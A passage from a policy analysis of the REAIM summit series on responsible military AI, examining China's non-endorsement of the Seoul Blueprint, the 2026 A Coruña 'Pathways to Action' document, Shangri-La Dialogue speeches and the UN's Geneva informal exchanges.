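China already preferred the UN when it endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023, so that preference alone cannot explain why it did not endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. Unlike the Call, the Blueprint acknowledges the UN's work. But it names the American Political Declaration in the same point, and Chinese officials may not have wanted to support a text that gave the two comparable standing.

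China has also been careful about how large a role it wants for the UN in military matters. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), its response to the Secretary-General's request for views, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes of the UN "fulfilling its due role" and welcomes other "inclusive platforms" for discussion. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, asked for "an appropriate role" for the UN, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China also helped pay for a new centre on AI, peace and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, but so did the other four permanent members of the Security Council, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

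Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, puts more weight on distrust. He told Fox News (2024) that China is "always wary" of international agreements it has not helped to design, and that it sees such efforts as attempts to limit its military use of AI. American partners did organise the Seoul summit, and the Initiative's language on exclusive groups shows that China worries about being shut out. But "always" is too strong, because China endorsed the result of the summit in The Hague, which the Netherlands and South Korea had also organised, and in December it supported the resolution from the same two governments.

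Russia's absence explains China's decision even less. *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (DW, 2024) reports that the organisers excluded Russia from the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine. Neither Herman nor Hong argues that China withheld its endorsement in solidarity. Russia was also absent from the Hague summit for the same reason, and in December China voted for the resolution that Russia opposed.

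### More specific commitments

The document clearly changed between The Hague and Seoul. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* described the Call to Action as "modest" and reported that officials considered the Blueprint more action-oriented. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that governments were moving from shared understanding "more towards action". China may have been willing to endorse a general statement but not a more detailed one. Lee did not draw this conclusion, but it fits the timing better than the other proposed explanations.

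She also quoted Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute, who warned that moving "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. He was speaking generally, and he called the Blueprint itself an "incremental step forward".

A wish to keep its freedom of action may not explain why China declined to endorse the Blueprint, which commits nobody to very much. Klare and Liang call its proposals "relatively unrestrictive". China lost no freedom of action by endorsing the Call to Action, and would have lost little by endorsing the Blueprint.

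Even a non-binding text can be cited against a government that has endorsed it. After the summit, Brekelmans wrote on X, in a post that DW quoted, that agreed principles were needed partly "to confront countries that break rules". He did not name China, but a Chinese official who read this could reasonably have concluded that the Dutch meant REAIM's texts to be used against some country, and a more specific text would be easier to use in this way.

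Hong describes a more material motive. Some observers, he writes, suspect that China wants to be free to compete with the United States in adopting military AI, at a time when American restrictions limit its access to advanced chips. This is plausible as a general attitude, but it does not fully explain the decision in Seoul, since the United States was in the same competition and endorsed the Blueprint.

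By the Seoul summit, China also had its own text to promote. It had endorsed the Call to Action eight months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and when Dragon TV asked Mao about Seoul, she recommended the Initiative. The most likely explanation is that China saw little benefit in endorsing a more detailed document that others had written, when it could attend, present its own principles and support a milder text at the UN. This is an inference, but it fits China's later decision not to endorse the A Coruña document in 2026, although RSIS (2026) notes that the United States did not endorse it either.

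India and Israel also attended in Seoul without endorsing the Blueprint, and neither had endorsed the Call to Action. Reasons specific to China, such as its rivalry with Washington or its own Initiative, cannot explain their decisions. Like China, both voted for resolution 79/239 in December. Israel joined the United States in voting against a similar resolution in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

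## After Seoul, 2025–2026: ministers' speeches in Singapore, the A Coruña summit and the UN

The clearest promotion of REAIM at the Dialogue came on 31 May 2025, almost nine months after the Seoul summit, when the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, mentioned the series by name. Fewer governments later endorsed the third summit's document than had endorsed either of the earlier ones, and at the 2026 Dialogue neither the Dutch nor the Singaporean minister named REAIM in the published text of their speech.

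### The Dialogue of May 2025

Brekelmans (2025) spoke mostly about nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal in 1994 in return for promises from Russia and others, and he argued that Russia's invasion taught other countries not to disarm or trust treaties. He then asked what would happen if an AI system misread an adversary's intentions or if someone hacked a command system, and said that AI without "meaningful human control" could become a threat unlike any before it.

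He spent two sentences on REAIM, presenting it as part of the Dutch response. He said the Netherlands had started the first summit in The Hague in 2023 and was calling for "robust, international agreements" on the military use of AI. He did not mention the later Seoul summit, the Blueprint for Action or the summit that Spain was due to host, and he did not ask any government to endorse anything.

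Brekelmans did not say whether the agreements should be binding. Dutch ministers had told parliament in 2023 that international agreements on military AI were their final goal, so he was probably restating existing policy.

Brekelmans was also unlikely to win over China that day. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, did not attend in 2025, and China instead sent a delegation from the PLA's National Defence University led by Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng. In the same speech, Brekelmans criticised China for the secrecy of its nuclear expansion and for supporting Russia's war.

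The next day, Singapore's new defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, called for new guardrails against emerging dangers but did not mention AI or REAIM (Chan 2025, *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*). His example was protecting undersea cables and pipelines, for which he promised a set of principles.

### The summit in A Coruña

The organisers had planned to hold the third REAIM summit in the second half of 2025, but it took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 registered participants, with over 80 delegations from countries and international organisations. About 2,000 people attended each of the earlier summits.

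When the summit closed, 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed its document, Pathways to Action, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total had risen to 40 three weeks later, according to Harjani and Liu's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 governments. That is still about a quarter fewer than the 61 that had endorsed the Blueprint by the end of the Seoul summit.

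Roughly two thirds of the 45 endorsers are European. Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members among them. Brunei endorsed the Blueprint but not this document. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states that endorsed it. Neither the United States nor China did, and Harjani and Liu point out that every earlier REAIM text had the support of at least one of them.

### What Pathways to Action adds

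The REAIM Pathways to Action has 28 paragraphs and, like the earlier documents, creates no legal duty. Its endorsers again "invite all stakeholders" to act, and many of the invitations begin with soft verbs such as "consider" and "encourage". But a defence ministry could use much of it as a list of tasks, which it could hardly do with the Blueprint.

The Blueprint committed its endorsers only to further discussions on measures such as testing. Paragraph 15 of Pathways recommends that governments write testing requirements into their doctrine and procurement rules, certify systems where appropriate, and limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it. An army that had approved a program for sorting satellite images would then need to test it again before using it to choose targets.

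Paragraph 18 recommends audit trails and incident reports, and paragraph 20 recommends digital forensics and after-action reviews, all of which would make it easier to find out what went wrong after a failure. Paragraph 21 encourages each government to appoint a national focal point, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". A journalist or member of parliament can check whether such an officer exists much more easily than whether a government has ensured "appropriate" human involvement.

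Paragraph 12 says that AI systems that advise commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement. The proper degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances, including the operators' training and fatigue. The Blueprint had no such reminder of human limits. Paragraph 14 asks governments to consider assessing a system's risks before deploying it and updating the assessment as conditions change. Paragraph 11 warns that AI may improve faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence (systems as capable as people across most tasks) and superintelligence (systems far more capable than people).

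The main international proposals are voluntary confidence-building measures, which help governments avoid misreading one another. Paragraph 23 of the document suggests that governments share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Such measures are most valuable between rivals, but most of the 45 endorsers are already on good terms. Pakistan endorsed the document but India did not, and neither did the United States or China.

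Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu compared it with the September 2025 report of the Global Commission, the expert body announced in The Hague, and found only two of the Commission's five core recommendations in it: grounding military AI in ethics and international law, and adopting national policies that keep people responsible. The three missing recommendations are a binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Harjani and Liu found the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. This explains why a binding agreement was unattainable, but not why Pathways also lacks the Blueprint's non-binding sentence on nuclear weapons, which several nuclear-armed states had accepted.

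### Why the United States and China did not endorse it

The Reuters report quotes no American official on the decision. The best official evidence of the reasons for it comes from the UN three months earlier, when the United States voted in committee against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime" to bring a critical technology under central control. The association connected this position with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

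That statement concerned a UN resolution, whereas REAIM is a voluntary summit series run by friendly governments and is far from a global regime. But Trump had succeeded Biden since the Seoul summit, and his administration both cast the UN vote and withheld its endorsement in A Coruña. The most likely reason for withholding it is therefore a general dislike of international rules on AI. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also describes the United States as stepping back from leadership on the subject, and notes that both it and China sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul.

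Most of the other reported reasons concern governments that might have been expected to endorse. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. Horowitz and Kahn think that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to commit to principles that a great power may oppose. Most members of the European Union are on the Spanish list, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are not. Their absence fits this explanation, but none of the four has been quoted as giving it.

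Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Brekelmans spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. According to the ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces in English, Li wanted relevant weapon systems to remain under human control at all times and the UN to play "its due role". He also said China would keep introducing AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms race. The summary contains no objection to Pathways.

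Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, thought China found terms such as "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead, and wanted room to develop its own military AI. Geopolitechs also sets out these reasons. Jin also thought the text too general to have much practical force. These are a journalist's opinions, and they are partly inconsistent, since a document with little practical force would do little to hold China back.

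The text of Pathways is better evidence, because it omits three passages from the Blueprint that might each have deterred China in Seoul: a sentence on nuclear weapons, a call for controls on "irresponsible actors" and a reference to the American Political Declaration. China still did not endorse, which suggests that none of those passages was decisive.

### The Dialogue of May 2026

The next Dialogue took place on 29–31 May 2026, less than four months after the A Coruña summit. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) said that no government wants "an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system", and that this was why Singapore had worked with the Netherlands and South Korea to convene global discussions on governing military AI. He almost certainly meant REAIM, on which Singapore had worked with both countries since 2024, but he did not name it or mention any of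 its documents.

Chan also described a "Regulation Paradox", in which governments that regulate too early may stifle innovation and those that regulate too late may find bad habits hard to reverse. He thought global institutions were necessary for legitimacy but did not want to be "held hostage by the lowest common denominator", so he said like-minded countries should form "coalitions of the able and willing" to try out ideas first. This is a fair description of how REAIM works now that the two largest military powers have declined to endorse its latest document.

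His main example was again undersea cables. The day before, Singapore and its partners had launched GUIDE, a set of non-binding principles for protecting them, with 17 countries taking part. The Dialogue itself adopted nothing, but Singapore had used two successive meetings to raise the problem and then announce the principles. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, took this as a sign that such conferences can achieve something practical (*The UN’s (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). No minister has used the Dialogue in this way for a REAIM document.

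The new Dutch defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, also spoke on 31 May. She urged middle powers to build coalitions and defend international law rather than become "spectators" while great powers compete (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026). Her published text does not mention REAIM or AI, though REAIM could easily have served as an example. The Dutch government notes that the spoken version takes precedence, so she may have mentioned them on the day.

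On a panel about strategic stability, the Dutch chief of defence, General Onno Eichelsheim, called AI "a huge risk in escalation" but added that armed forces were already using it and would continue to. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria of Pakistan warned that AI speeds up combat until people can no longer assess a situation in time and begin to act irrationally. Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross said AI could help protect civilians but that so far only the harm was visible.

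The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, which reports these remarks, includes China among the countries whose officers warned about AI. But the remarks it quotes from the Chinese panellist, PLA Major General Meng Xiangqing, are about nuclear weapons. He repeated China's policy of never using them first and proposed a treaty in which all five recognised nuclear powers would promise the same. The article does not record anyone on the panel mentioning REAIM and notes that the Dialogue produced no agreement on military AI.

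### The informal exchanges in Geneva

By then the Netherlands and South Korea had led a second resolution on military AI through the UN General Assembly. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China is not listed among the opponents or abstainers, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

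China was more reserved about two narrower resolutions that the Assembly adopted on the same day. It abstained on one about autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The other demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Harjani and Liu write that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained, as it was not among the nine opponents. Britain and France voted against it, although both had endorsed the Blueprint's sentence on the same subject.

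The general resolution set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. According to Ong, governments negotiated even this cautiously. Some delegations asked what kind of meeting they were agreeing to, and one participant suggested a series of webinars. Others wanted assurance that the talks would not commit them to any later position. The sponsors settled on the word "exchanges" because most delegations could accept it. The meeting only had to produce a factual summary, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to send to the Assembly's disarmament committee in autumn 2026.

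The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 and were the first UN meeting of their kind on military AI, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States did not attend. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also spoke, according to Fudan University.

Participants discussed systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran earlier in the year. Many feared that faster decisions would leave less time for judgement and so cause more civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. In *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), Privacy International called for a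 treaty on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including systems that only advise commanders, until rules and safeguards exist. Governments did not agree on any of these measures, though most thought further talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that they use the following months to prepare next steps for the autumn session of the General Assembly.

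Two weeks later, at an event in Beijing, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He preferred a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that the United States and China would discuss it. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued at the same event that the two countries should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. In October the institute announced a new forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, but ABC News reported that Geiss was vague about what it would do.

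### Whether REAIM is still needed

With a UN process under way, governments may ask why they should also pay for REAIM summits. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, see the Geneva exchanges as a possible basis for a single UN forum that would bring the scattered initiatives together and include every state. They don't expect this to be easy, because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

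The UN has wider support, with 167 votes for its resolution compared with 45 endorsements of Pathways. But voting for a three-day meeting is a much smaller commitment for a government than endorsing a list of practices for its own armed forces.

According to paragraph 5 of Pathways, REAIM's "distinct added value" lies in bringing companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. This is less distinctive now that the UN has opened the Geneva exchanges to the same groups. A stronger argument for REAIM is that it can attract people who run armed forces. Ong thinks the UN's disarmament tradition, which aims to restrict weapons, puts off defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly, and that diplomats and lawyers cannot arrange cooperation on testing without those ministries. Ong prefers large defence conferences, where like-minded ministries could start with small projects.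 The same reasoning supports REAIM, which Horowitz and Kahn describe as a bridge between UN diplomacy and what armed forces are doing.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue REAIM whether or not the United States and China take much part. They suggest REAIM could take over some of the training and other assistance previously provided under the American Political Declaration. Harjani and Liu argue that the UN process did not draw support away from REAIM, since the same two governments sponsor both. They see the UN resolutions as a way to bring ideas from the summits to more states.

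Another reason to keep both forums is that different countries attend them. Russia takes part at the UN, but the organisers kept it out of the first two REAIM summits. The United States sent a delegation to A Coruña but none to Geneva.

A fourth summit would be much harder to justify if it only produced another declaration. Harjani and Liu suggest that REAIM move away from declarations and work on putting safeguards into practice. The 45 endorsers of Pathways could start by comparing their methods of testing and legal review, and they would not need agreement from the United States or China to do so.

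A fourth summit is uncertain. Paragraph 28 of Pathways addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts" but names none. Harjani and Liu reported that the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of a summit in 2027, and no government appears to have announced a host or date since.
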